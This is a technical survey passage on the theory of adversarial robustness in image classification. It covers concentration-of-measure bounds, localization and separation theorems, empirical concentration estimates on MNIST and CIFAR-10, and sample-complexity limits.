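Pairing examples from different classes gives limits of this kind more directly. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) starts from the observation that if an attacker can make two examples from different classes indistinguishable, any classifier can get at most one of them right. Dohmatob's generalisation of the paper's result implies that if two classes are equally likely and such pairs cover a share s of each, every classifier has an error rate of at least s/2 under attack.

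On the concentric spheres, an attacker who can move points by 0.15 can make every inner point meet the outer point in the same direction from the center, at radius 1.15. Every point in both classes belongs to such a pair, so every classifier is wrong at least half of the time under this attack. With any smaller step there are no such pairs, so the classifier that compares a point's distance from the center with 1.15 can be robust.

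The cube theorem, like the generator theorem, applies to human vision. Suppose that for half of all 96-by-96 colour pictures of dogs, no change of norm 5 would stop people from seeing a dog. People see a dog in far less than half of the cube, so the theorem's condition holds and the peak density of the dog class must be at least 2 × 10³⁵. A density that high requires less concentration than it seems to, because a class spread evenly over a cube of side 0.997 would already reach it.

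## Which data distributions allow a robust classifier?

The cube theorem does not guarantee adversarial examples for a class with a very high peak density, and Shafahi and colleagues list high density as one way to escape their results. Low-dimensional data are the extreme case, because a class whose pictures lie on a surface inside the cube has no volume and an infinite peak density.

They argue that the theorem still matters for such data, because adding random noise to every pixel gives the class some volume. But the resulting guarantee is weak. Suppose a class contains a single mid-grey picture of 96 by 96 pixels, and the noise changes each value by up to 0.03. The peak density is then (1/0.06)ⁿ, and the theorem guarantees nothing until the attacker's step reaches about 157, which is nearly the diagonal of the cube.

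A classifier could also answer "don't know" on most of the cube and give real labels only in a tiny region, but an attacker could still do damage by pushing pictures into the "don't know" region. Alternatively, adversarial examples may exist but be too computationally hard to find, for instance because the network's output is so flat around an input that a gradient search has no direction to follow.

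Shafahi and colleagues also suggest shrinking the input, for example by compressing it, which would help if lower-dimensional data were easier to defend. However, they prove that in at least one case, dimension alone doesn't affect how easy the data is to defend.

### Enlarging a picture does not change the limit

MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the digits by copying every pixel into a b×b block, which multiplies the number of dimensions by b². This also multiplies the Euclidean norm of every picture by b, because each squared pixel value appears b² times in the sum under the square root.

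Their theorem shows that the perturbation needed also grows by a factor of exactly b. Perturbations of size ε can fool every classifier of the small digits on at least a share p of a class if and only if perturbations of size bε can do the same to every classifier of the enlarged digits.

The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other. Any classifier of enlarged digits can classify small digits if they are enlarged first. By assumption, changes of norm ε fool this combined classifier on a share p of the class, and enlargement turns each of them into a change of norm bε that fools the original classifier. Conversely, any classifier of small digits can classify enlarged digits if each block is averaged first. Averaging turns a change of norm bε into one of norm at most ε, so any change that fools the combined classifier gives a change within ε that fools the original.

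The best achievable robustness, relative to the norm of the pictures, is therefore the same at every size. The cube theorem cannot establish this limit, because copied pixels confine the enlarged digits to a 784-dimensional flat surface, which makes their peak density infinite whenever b is above 1. (Shafahi and colleagues write that the peak density grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions, but this is not strictly true.) The infinite density makes the theorem's bound empty, and an empty bound is not evidence that the data are easy to defend.

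With ordinary training, networks for larger digits were easier to fool. After adversarial training, each doubling of the picture's width doubled the step the networks could withstand, as the theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this at least partly to CIFAR-10's more varied classes, which probably have lower peak densities. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the experiments inconclusive because enlarged digits are so simple.

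### A robust classifier needs a small region

Pal and colleagues ask what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. They assume that the data lie in the unit ball in n dimensions, at least ε from its surface, so moving an input by up to ε keeps it inside the ball. They use the corrupted-instance definition, under which a classifier f fails on an input x if it gives any point within ε of x a label other than x's.

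Their first theorem states that if the classifier f fails on at most a fraction δ of inputs, then at least one class is localized, meaning that at least 1 − δ of its probability lies in a volume of at most C · exp(−nε).

The overall failure rate is an average over the classes, so f fails on at most a share δ of some class k. Let A be the region that f labels k, and let the core of A be the points whose surrounding ball of radius ε lies entirely inside A. A member of class k is safe only if it lies in the core, so the core holds at least 1 − δ of the class.

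The Brunn-Minkowski inequality limits the core's volume. For two sets E and F, let E + F be the set of all sums of a point in E and a point in F. Then

Vol(E + F)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(E)^(1/n) + Vol(F)^(1/n)

Let E be the core and F the ball of radius ε around the origin. Every sum of their points lies in A. The n-th root of F's volume is ε times that of the unit ball, and therefore at least ε times that of A, because A lies inside the unit ball. This gives

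Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(core)^(1/n) + ε · Vol(A)^(1/n)

Vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ · Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε) · Vol(A)

The core is the small set in the theorem, with C = Vol(A). If K classes are equally likely, f fails on at most a fraction Kδ of each class, so the same argument shows that every class is localized.

With 27,648 dimensions and ε = 0.01, the core occupies less than 10⁻¹²⁰ of A's volume. Since people classify natural images robustly, Pal and colleagues infer that these images are probably localized.

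This volume is small mostly because of the assumptions, though. Data that stay at least ε from the surface lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, whose volume is (1 − ε)ⁿ times the unit ball's. Every class is therefore localized with C equal to the volume of the unit ball, whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem improves on this only by replacing the unit ball's volume with that of A.

If 95% of pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, a constant classifier that always answers "dog" fails on only 5% of pictures, however far the attacker can move them. Its region A is the whole ball, so the theorem gives no new information about the dogs or the cats.

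Results for the unit cube avoid the edge effect because they allow data right up to the boundary. Shafahi and colleagues consider a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube. They prove that if no member of the class has an adversarial example within ε, the support of the class has volume below ½ · exp(−πε²), which is about 4 × 10⁻³⁵ for ε = 5.

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) proves a similar result for an attacker who can change up to k of the n pixel values by any amount. The safe members of some class must fit into a volume of at most exp(−k²/n)/(1 − Vol(A)). If A fills at most half of the cube, this volume must be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a classifier to resist changes to 1,000 of 27,648 values.

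### The regions must also be far apart

Localization alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same small set, and then no classifier could separate them even without an attacker. Pal and colleagues add a condition on the distance between classes. Each class k needs a set Sₖ that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of class k may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. They prove in their second theorem that some classifier then fails on at most δ + γ of inputs when the attacker's step is ε.

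The classifier answers k at every point that is within ε of Sₖ and of no other set. Elsewhere its answer is arbitrary. Suppose x is a member of class k that lies in Sₖ and is more than 2ε from every other set, and the attacker moves it to x′. Then x′ is within ε of Sₖ. It can't also be within ε of another set, because x would then be within 2ε of that set. The classifier therefore answers k at x′. The members of class k that this argument doesn't cover have a total probability of at most δ + γ.

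The proof depends only on the distance between the sets, not on their volume. For the concentric spheres, the sets can be the spheres themselves, and the theorem gives a classifier that makes no errors for steps below 0.15.

The required separation cannot, in general, be reduced from 2ε to ε, although Pal and colleagues suggest that a better construction might achieve this. In the spheres example, a step of 0.2 is too short to reach the other sphere, but every classifier already fails at least half of the time at a step of 0.15.

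*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) proves that, for two equally likely classes, the lower bound on the failure rate from pairing examples of different classes is exact. The lowest possible failure rate is s/2, where s is the largest share of each class that can be paired with examples of the other class at most 2ε away.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* works out the same limit for Gaussian data and finds that linear classifiers achieve it. For two spherical Gaussian classes with standard deviation σ and centres a distance D apart, the lowest failure rate is Φ(−(D/2 − ε)/σ) as long as ε is below D/2. If D = 6σ and ε = σ, the lowest failure rate is 2.3% in any number of dimensions, compared with 0.13% without an attacker.

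### A tightly packed class on a sphere

Pal and colleagues describe an example where the sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no useful bound. Two equally likely classes lie on the unit sphere, with distance measured along the surface. Every member of class 1 is within 0.1 of a fixed point P, and class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere.

At distance θ from P, the density of class 1 is proportional to 1/sinⁿ⁻²θ. The points at that distance form a smaller sphere whose size is proportional to sinⁿ⁻²θ. The two factors cancel, so the distances of class 1 points from P are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. With a uniform density, almost all of these points would lie at the outer edge.

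The density is infinite at P, so V_c is infinite and the sphere theorem gives no guarantee about class 1. A classifier that makes a flat cut through the sphere at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes perfectly. In high dimensions, an attacker who can move inputs by ε can push a fraction 10ε of class 1 across the cut, but almost none of class 2. Under this attack, the classifier fails on about 5% of all inputs at ε = 0.01, and on all of class 1 at ε = 0.1.

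A cut at distance 0.5 from P does far better, because in 100 dimensions nearly all of class 2 is about a quarter of the way around the sphere from P. No step shorter than 0.4 can move a member of class 1 across this cut. By the bound of Aubrun and colleagues, such a step can move fewer than one in ten billion members of class 2 across it. Concentration of measure makes classifiers vulnerable in the impossibility theorems, but here it helps by keeping nearly all of class 2 away from class 1.

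Class 2 covers almost the whole sphere, so it is not localized relative to the sphere's surface. On a surface with no edge, therefore, equally likely classes don't all have to be localized.

The example is consistent with the earlier theorems. If another classifier got 1% of class 2 wrong, at least half of class 2 would lie within about 0.23 of an error, because class 2 is almost uniform on the sphere. So although a robust classifier exists for these data, a classifier with an ordinary error rate would still be vulnerable.

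### Classes near different subspaces

Researchers in computer vision often model the images of one object, such as a face under changing light, as points near a linear subspace, a flat surface through the origin. Pal and colleagues illustrate this with two classes in a cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. Class 1 is uniform over a thin slab where the first coordinate has absolute value at most e^(−α)/2, and class 2 is uniform over the same kind of slab for the second coordinate.

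The slabs cross, so some members of each class are close to the other class. The share of class 1 within 2ε of the other slab is e^(−α)/2 + 2ε, which is also the upper limit on the failure rate. For α = 5 and ε = 0.01, this limit is about 2.3% in any number of dimensions. Each slab fills about 0.34% of the cube, so the classes don't need exponentially small volumes for a robust classifier to exist. But a step of 0.01 is tiny compared with the distance between two random points in this cube, which is typically about 136 in 27,648 dimensions.

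For classes on low-dimensional subspaces, Pal and colleagues also built a classifier from training data. It approximates each input with a combination of a few training pictures, then outputs the most common label among the training pictures that determine the combination. Those pictures stay the same throughout a polyhedron around the input, so the predicted label does too. The polyhedron can include some very large changes to the input.

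A test on MNIST compared the new classifier with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Images were scaled to norm 1, and changes to them were confined to the new classifier's polyhedra. An attack with a norm of about 0.4 pushed the smoothed network's accuracy below chance, while the new classifier kept its accuracy of about 97%. This test favours the new classifier, because its answer cannot change inside its own polyhedra.

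### From existence to a working classifier

The second theorem of Pal and colleagues proves that a robust classifier exists but does not, in general, give a way to find it. The sets Sₖ may be too complicated to learn from examples. Pal and colleagues note that their result is compatible with proofs that finding a robust classifier can be computationally hard. Zhao also distinguishes whether a robust classifier exists from whether known algorithms can find it.

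Later work replaced the unknown sets with simple shapes. Pal and colleagues (2024) used boxes to defend against changes to a few pixels. Each box sets a permitted range for every pixel, and a picture's distance from a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges. The classifier gives the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most 1, so if the nearest box with a different label is m pixels further away, changing fewer than m/2 pixels cannot change the answer.

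On MNIST, the method guaranteed at least 50% accuracy against changes to 13 pixels, compared with 12 for the best earlier method. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it was 22 pixels compared with 16. Pal and colleagues found the boxes hard to learn for more complex datasets.

In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) represent each class with an ellipsoid. If each class is Gaussian, its mean and covariance determine an ellipsoid that contains most of its probability, and the separation condition becomes a formula that a computer can check. Their classifier chooses the class with the nearest ellipsoid, after adjusting for the ellipsoid's size and the class's frequency. The gap between the scores of the top two classes gives a radius within which the prediction cannot change.

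Photographs are not Gaussian, so the method first turns each picture into a vector with a pretrained network, fine-tuned to make the vectors of each class roughly Gaussian. If the relative entropy between the real vectors and the fitted Gaussians is κ, the certified accuracy (the share of inputs that the method classifies correctly with a sufficient radius) falls by at most √(κ/2). A κ of 0.02 can therefore lower certified accuracy by up to ten percentage points, and a κ of 2 leaves no guarantee.

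On CIFAR-10, Emmanouilidis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 78.2% against changes of norm 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the best earlier method in their comparison. On ImageNet, they report 45.7% at norm 1, well below the 67.0% of a much slower method that uses diffusion models. The radii they certify depend on how much the pretrained network can amplify a small change to the image. They estimate this by sampling, which can miss the worst case, so the radii for real images are not strictly proved.

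## Do real image datasets meet the theorems' assumptions?

The theorems about imperfect classifiers apply to a dataset only if the probability of every set of a given starting probability rises quickly as the set expands. One set whose probability rises slowly is enough to show that a dataset does not meet this assumption. Gilmer and colleagues found such a set for the MNIST digits and reported it in the same paper as their sphere theorem.

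### One half-space in MNIST

On a sphere, every flat cut that slices off 1% of the points is equally far from the rest, because a sphere looks the same from every direction. MNIST varies more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks its 784 perpendicular principal directions by how much the data vary along them, and most of the variation between digits lies along about 100 of them. Gilmer and colleagues placed a cut across the direction with the most variation so that 1% of the training images lay beyond it. The half-space beyond the cut also held 1% of the test images, and its average distance from a test image was 6.59.

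A change of norm 6.59 is equivalent to turning 43 pixels from black to white. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3, equivalent to flipping fewer than two pixels.

The sphere theorem covers error sets of every shape. To explain the network's distance of 1.3, an MNIST version would have to show that every set containing about 1% of the digits is, on average, about that close. The half-space is five times as far away, so no such theorem can be true. A weaker theorem could still hold, but its upper bound on the average distance would have to be at least 6.59, which would not explain the network's vulnerability. The half-space also contains pixel patterns that are not digits, so the distance to its in-distribution members is, if anything, larger.

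No trained network has this half-space as its error set. But an adversarially trained network from another group had an error rate of 1.4% and an average distance of 5.0 to the nearest error. That distance is nearly four times the ordinary network's, even though the adversarially trained network made twice as many errors. The true average is probably somewhat below 5.0, because finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general and an attack can miss it. On the spheres, the measured networks were already close to the bound, so no network could have gained this much distance without making fewer errors.

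MNIST also has sets that contain very few digits but lie very close to the digits on average. A half-space cut across a direction in which the digits vary little contained only 0.01% of them, and the average distance from a digit to the half-space was 0.084. Errors on MNIST could therefore lie at very different distances from the digits, and a network's error rate alone does not determine how far away they are.

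### Estimating concentration from samples

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues turned this kind of search into a general method. For an error rate α and an attacker's step ε, they wanted to know

h(α, ε) = inf { μ(E_ε) : μ(E) ≥ α }

Let h be the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of an error when a classifier's error rate is at least α. Such a classifier's robust accuracy (its accuracy under attack) is at most 1 − h.

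Nobody knows μ for photographs, so Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced probabilities with frequencies in a sample. This fails if the search can use any set. For example, tiny balls around 1% of the sample images contain 1% of the sample, and expanding them adds hardly any other sample images because images lie far apart, but a new image would almost never fall inside the balls. The researchers therefore used families of sets simple enough for sample frequencies to be reliable, both for the sets and for their expansions. When they tried sets defined by neural networks, the results on training and test images differed widely.

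The error set was everything outside T boxes for attackers who can change every pixel by up to ε, and a union of T balls for attacks measured by straight-line distance. To place the boxes, the algorithm grouped the most tightly packed images into clusters and drew a box around each, leaving the unusual images outside as errors. The estimate provably converges to h as T grows, provided the sample contains at least T⁴ images.

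On MNIST, allowing changes of up to 0.3 per pixel expanded the best region from 1.35% of test images to 8.28%. A classifier that erred only on the original region would have a robust accuracy of about 92%, and an adversarially trained network from 2018 had already reached 89%. On CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8/255 expanded a region from 14.2% of images to 29.2%. A classifier that erred only on that original region would have a robust accuracy of about 71%, compared with 47% for the adversarially trained network.

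These estimates mostly err by making the data look more concentrated than they are. Apart from sampling error, h is at most the probability of the expansion of any region the search finds, but the search can miss a region that grows more slowly. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore good evidence that concentration of measure did not account for the network's low robustness. The MNIST result is weaker evidence that the network was near its limit, because a better search might raise the estimated limit.

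With straight-line distance, the balls already improved on the earlier half-space. For a step of 4.74 on MNIST, the half-space grew from 1.2% to 23.4%, while a union of 20 balls grew from 1.1% to 10.1%.

### Half-spaces on photographs

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, went back to flat cuts for attacks that change every pixel. They extended the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to stretched Gaussian distributions and to other ways of measuring distance. For a Gaussian with covariance Σ and the ℓp norm with p at least 2,

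μ(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖ₚ)

With straight-line distance (p = 2), the denominator is the largest standard deviation in any direction, and a cut across that direction grows as slowly as the inequality allows. Gilmer and colleagues had chosen this kind of cut for MNIST.

Half-spaces are also easy to work with, because the expansion of a half-space is another half-space and a short formula gives the distance from any image to a half-space. The algorithm computes the principal directions, tries altered versions of each, and keeps the half-space whose expansion contains the fewest images.

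On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the half-space grew from 5.2% of test images to 6.3%, while the best region from the earlier method had grown from 5.9% to 18.1%. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, the half-space grew from 1.25% to 1.75%, while the earlier method's region had grown to 7.2%. The adversarially trained MNIST network was therefore not close to a limit set by concentration.

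A half-space can grow this slowly because pixel values in photographs are correlated. Images drawn uniformly from a cube nearly all have about the same average brightness, so a tiny change can make an image brighter than most of the others. Real photographs range from dark to bright, so the same change moves a photograph past only a few others.

Prescott and colleagues checked the method on 784-dimensional Gaussian data, for which theory gives the exact answer. For a set of probability one half, expanded by a distance equal to one coordinate's standard deviation, the estimate was 84.18% and the true value 84.13%. Every region the older method found expanded to cover all the data. The check favours the new method because half-spaces are optimal for Gaussian data, and it does not show that they are optimal for photographs. This matters little on CIFAR-10, because the estimate there was only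 about one percentage point above the probability of the region itself, and an expansion can never be smaller than the original region.

They also divided the possible error into three parts: the family of sets may not contain the slowest-growing set, the sample may not be representative of the distribution, and the search may miss the best member of the family. A richer family reduces the first part but needs more images and makes the search harder. This is why simple half-spaces could do better than collections of boxes, even though such collections can in principle approximate any set.

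The result shows only that a suitable error set exists. Building the corresponding classifier would require knowing the correct label of every image outside the half-space, and there may be no learning algorithm that can produce that classifier.

### A separate generator for each class

Fawzi and colleagues had estimated robustness limits with a single smooth generator for all classes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, gave each class its own, so the classes no longer had to blend into one another. If class i has a share pᵢ of the data, error rate αᵢ and a generator with Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, expanding the errors in each latent space shows that the share of images with an in-distribution error within ε is at least

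Σᵢ pᵢ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(αᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ) − δ

The δ allows each generator to exceed its Lipschitz constant on a small share of latent vectors.

For MNIST, the estimated constant L was between 7.8 and 10.3 for the digits 0 to 4, compared with 27 for a single generator of all ten digits. With L = 10 and a step of 3, the formula guarantees only that an error set covering 1.5% of each class expands to at least about 3%. Zhang and colleagues put the single generator's constant into the earlier theorem and got no limit for steps below 3.

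They then trained robust classifiers on generated pictures. On the digits, the formula's upper limit on robust accuracy was 97.2% for a step of 3, but the best network reached 58.9%. On ten ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the limit for a step of 2 was 81.8% and the best network reached 49.1%.

To estimate each constant, the researchers compared each of 1,000 latent vectors with 2,000 random neighbours. Random neighbours rarely lie in the direction in which the picture changes fastest, so the estimates are too low. A larger constant would raise the limit and widen the gap between it and the trained networks.

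The formula gives only a lower bound on how fast errors spread, so the true limit on robustness could be well below 81.8%. Zhang and colleagues tested this by searching the latent space for in-distribution errors. The networks were much more robust to these than to unconstrained changes, and on the ImageNet classes they came fairly close to the formula's limit. A classifier's in-distribution robustness is a lower bound on what is achievable, because another classifier could make the same errors on the distribution's support and none outside it. If the search was thorough, the true limit must lie between the networks' in-distribution robustness and the formula's limit, which is a narrow range for the ImageNet classes. But latent-space searches are hard to initialize well and can miss nearby errors, which would overstate the networks' robustness.

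### Errors on ambiguous pictures

All of these estimates allow the error set to be anywhere, regardless of the labels. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that this makes the limits unrealistically high. For two Gaussian classes side by side, the slowest-growing error set is a half-space on the side of one class farthest from the other. A classifier with this error set would misclassify the easiest examples but classify every borderline example correctly.

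They therefore required the error set to contain ambiguous pictures. CIFAR-10H, a set of human judgements of the CIFAR-10 test images, records how often people chose each label. The label uncertainty of a picture is

1 − (share choosing the official label) + (largest share choosing any other label)

If an image's official label is "cat", and 90% of people see a cat while 10% see a dog, its uncertainty is 0.2. Uncertainty averaged below 0.1 across all CIFAR-10 test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 across the images that leading robust networks got wrong.

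Requiring the error set to have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17 lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to about 82% for classifiers with at least 8% error. The best network in their comparison reached 66%. The table lists the CIFAR-10 estimates, all for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

| Source of the figure | Error rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, outside boxes | 14.2% | 70.8% possible |
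| Mahloujifar and colleagues, outside boxes | 5.9% | 81.9% possible |
| Prescott and colleagues, half-spaces | 5.2% | 93.7% possible |
| Zhang and Evans, any error set | 8% | 90% possible |
| Zhang and Evans, ambiguous error sets | 8% | 82% possible |
| Adversarially trained network, 2018 | 12.7% | 47.0% achieved |
| Best network in the 2021 comparison | 8% | 66% achieved |

The 82% is not a limit on every classifier. The 0.17 threshold describes existing networks, and a future network whose errors fell on less ambiguous pictures would not meet it. The search may also have missed slower-growing regions, so even networks that meet the threshold might exceed 82%.

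Images with ambiguous labels directly account for only a small part of the vulnerability. When Zhang and Evans had one robust network abstain on the 2% of test images with the most uncertain labels, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%.

### How localized are image classes?

The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues has a different requirement: no class may have too high a peak density. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this in June 2026 by measuring how small a volume each class occupies, and how that volume changes with resolution. They used three datasets of larger pictures, which they shrank to several sizes so that the content stayed the same:

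- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to identify which of ten generators made each one.

For each class, they drew a box around all the pictures, with its sides along the principal directions, and calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n

The typical width of the box, averaged geometrically over all n directions, is exp(−λ). A larger λ therefore means a more localized class.

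For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the typical width fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The average λ also rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for food and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the AI-generated pictures.

Even the lowest of these averages makes the cube theorem uninformative. At 32 by 32 pixels, n is 3,072, and a class confined to a box with λ = 0.80 has a peak density of at least exp(0.80 × 3,072), or about exp(2,458). The theorem guarantees adversarial examples only when this density times exp(−πε²)/(2πε) is below 1, which requires a step ε of about 28. That is about half the cube's diagonal of 55.4, and far enough to turn a uniform mid-grey picture into any other picture in the cube.

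The estimates of λ call for more caution than this conclusion. A box has zero volume if there are fewer pictures than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used flips, rotations, crops, filters and JPEG compression to produce at least 30,000 pictures per class. Each seed class had only 300 original photographs, so each photograph supplied about 100 variants. The width of the box in many directions may therefore reflect the editing more than the natural variety of seeds. The researchers describe the extra pictures as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

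The number of pictures per dimension also falls as resolution rises, from about ten at 32 by 32 pixels to barely more than one at 96 by 96, where n is 27,648. Even for independent Gaussian data, random matrix theory implies that this shortage would raise λ by about 0.03 at the smaller size and 0.4 at the larger. The 0.4 is a modest part of the seeds' increase of 2.1, but variants of the same photograph are far from independent, so the real effect is probably larger.

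Boxes can also make a class look less localized than it is, because if the pictures lie near a curved surface, most of the box around them is empty. The two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger. But the theorem would be informative at the step sizes of real attacks only if λ were close to zero, and no plausible correction would reduce it that much.

Much of the localization is common to all the images in a dataset. For the whole seed dataset, λ rose from 0.43 to 2.31, nearly as much as for single classes. Fine detail adds many dimensions in which photographs of any subject vary little. A high λ therefore does not mean that the classes are well separated, which Pal and colleagues' theorem also requires to guarantee a robust classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not measure separation, which they consider generally intractable for real images.

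### Attacks on larger pictures

If localization made classifiers robust, larger images should be harder to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by training 192 networks. They combined four architectures with four treatments (no defense, JPEG compression, denoising and adversarial training) and trained each combination separately on each dataset at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side.

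Their attack followed the gradient in small steps until the network's answer changed. For each network, they recorded the mean squared error (MSE, the average squared change per pixel value) that was enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The table gives this MSE for the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes. The last two columns give the corresponding norm, which is the square root of n times the MSE.

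| Dataset | MSE at 64 × 64 | MSE at 400 × 400 | Norm at 64 × 64 | Norm at 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The MSE fell by a factor of 6 to 23, so the attacks became easier by this measure. The norm of the adversarial change rose on all three datasets, but the norm of a picture grows about sixfold between the two sizes. The change therefore shrank relative to the picture, by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8.

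The cube theorem can't explain these attacks. For the seeds at 64 by 64 pixels, λ was 1.82, and the theorem gives no guarantee for steps smaller than about 84. A change of norm 2.9 was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of pictures.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks. The block-averaging argument that Shafahi and colleagues used for enlarged digits suggests that the number of pixels alone doesn't make the trend unavoidable. If a classifier averages a 256-by-256 picture down to 64 by 64 and then applies a 64-by-64 network, fooling it takes at least as large an MSE as fooling that network directly. On Food-30, fooling the best 64-by-64 network took an MSE of 3.16 × 10⁻⁴, nearly four times the 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ for the best network trained at 256 by 256.

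The comparison is approximate because the researchers shrank their pictures by interpolation rather than by averaging blocks. The small networks also tended to be less accurate on unaltered pictures, so some of the lost robustness may result from using fine detail to classify more accurately.

The result for one of the architectures supports the same interpretation. Its image encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, and always receives pictures resized to 224 by 224 pixels, so the number of inputs to the encoder never changed. Without any defense, the architecture's MSE on Food-30 still fell from 3.99 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.12 × 10⁻⁷ as the original pictures grew.

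The measured distortions are all upper limits on the distance to the nearest error. If the attack missed more nearby errors at low resolution than at high resolution, the trend would look steeper than it is. JPEG compression also makes the attack harder, because its rounding can leave a gradient search without a useful direction. But the trend appeared in most combinations of architecture and defense, so attack failures are unlikely to explain all of it.

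The researchers also extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label. If every label keeps at least a fixed share of the cube and the peak densities stay bounded, the extra distortion needed to reach a chosen label becomes negligible as n grows. On the seeds, the average MSE of a targeted attack fell from 3.8 times that of an untargeted attack at 64 by 64 pixels to 2.3 times at 400 by 400. The ratio also fell on Food-30, from 3.6 to 2.6, but rose slightly on ResynthDB, from 3.5 to 3.9. The results on two of the three datasets therefore match the theorem's prediction, but the measured densities are far too high for its guarantee to apply, so the match is weak evidence that concentration of measure is the cause.

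## Why do trained networks keep a small error set at all?

Gilmer and colleagues reduced the question of why networks are vulnerable on the concentric spheres to the question of why they make any errors there. Researchers have since used toy models to study four possible causes of such errors: too little training data, the training method, too few parameters and the amount of computation needed. Below, m is the number of training examples and p is the number of parameters.

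### Accuracy can need far less data than robustness

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two equally likely Gaussian classes centred at θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √n, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, which grows in proportion to n^(1/4). The attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε and succeeds if the classifier's answer differs from the original label.

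A single training example is enough to build an accurate classifier. The classifier labels each new input by the sign of its dot product with w, where w is the training example, with its sign reversed if it came from the class at −θ. Most of w is noise, but the noise largely cancels in the dot product, while the slight agreement between w and θ adds up over thousands of coordinates. With n = 10,000, σ = 6 and every coordinate of θ equal to 1 or −1, the error rate is about 0.3%.

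An attacker can change every coordinate so that each one pushes the dot product in the wrong direction. Changing each by 0.25, which is tiny compared with the noise, raises the error rate to about 72%. Averaging five examples reduces the noise in w and keeps the error rate under the same attack below 1%.

With m examples, this method produces a classifier whose boundary is about √n/√(1 + σ²/m) from a typical input. The attacker can move the input at most ε√n towards that boundary, so for small ε, most attacks fail once m exceeds about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√n.

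Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. When the coordinates of θ are drawn from a standard normal distribution and m is at most a constant times ε²√n/log n, the expected error rate under attack is at least (1 − 1/n)/2 for any algorithm and any type of classifier, which is about the error rate of always giving the same answer.

This limit follows from Bayes' rule. After m examples, with m much smaller than σ², the best estimate of θ has coordinates of typical size √m/σ. The largest of n such coordinates is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size, so when m is below the limit, every coordinate is smaller than ε. The attacker can then subtract the whole estimate from every input in the first class and add it to every input in the second. Given only the training data, the two perturbed classes have the same distribution, so no classifier trained on that data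 can do better than chance. The original proof uses only one perturbation per class, which works against every classifier trained on those examples.

In the numerical example, a classifier that used the true θ would have an error rate of about 10⁻⁶², so nearly all of the 0.3% error rate comes from the shortage of data.

The size of the gap depends on the distribution. In a second model, every coordinate is 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each coordinate to 1 or −1 erases any change smaller than 1 and closes the gap. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, was easier to defend than CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training set even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%. A shortage of data would produce this pattern, but the theorem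 does not prove that more photographs would fix it.

### A thousand points are enough on the spheres

Lack of data is a less convincing explanation for the spheres. The quadratic network made no errors when trained on unlimited data, but the ReLU network still made errors after training on 50 million examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* gives a method that needs far fewer examples.

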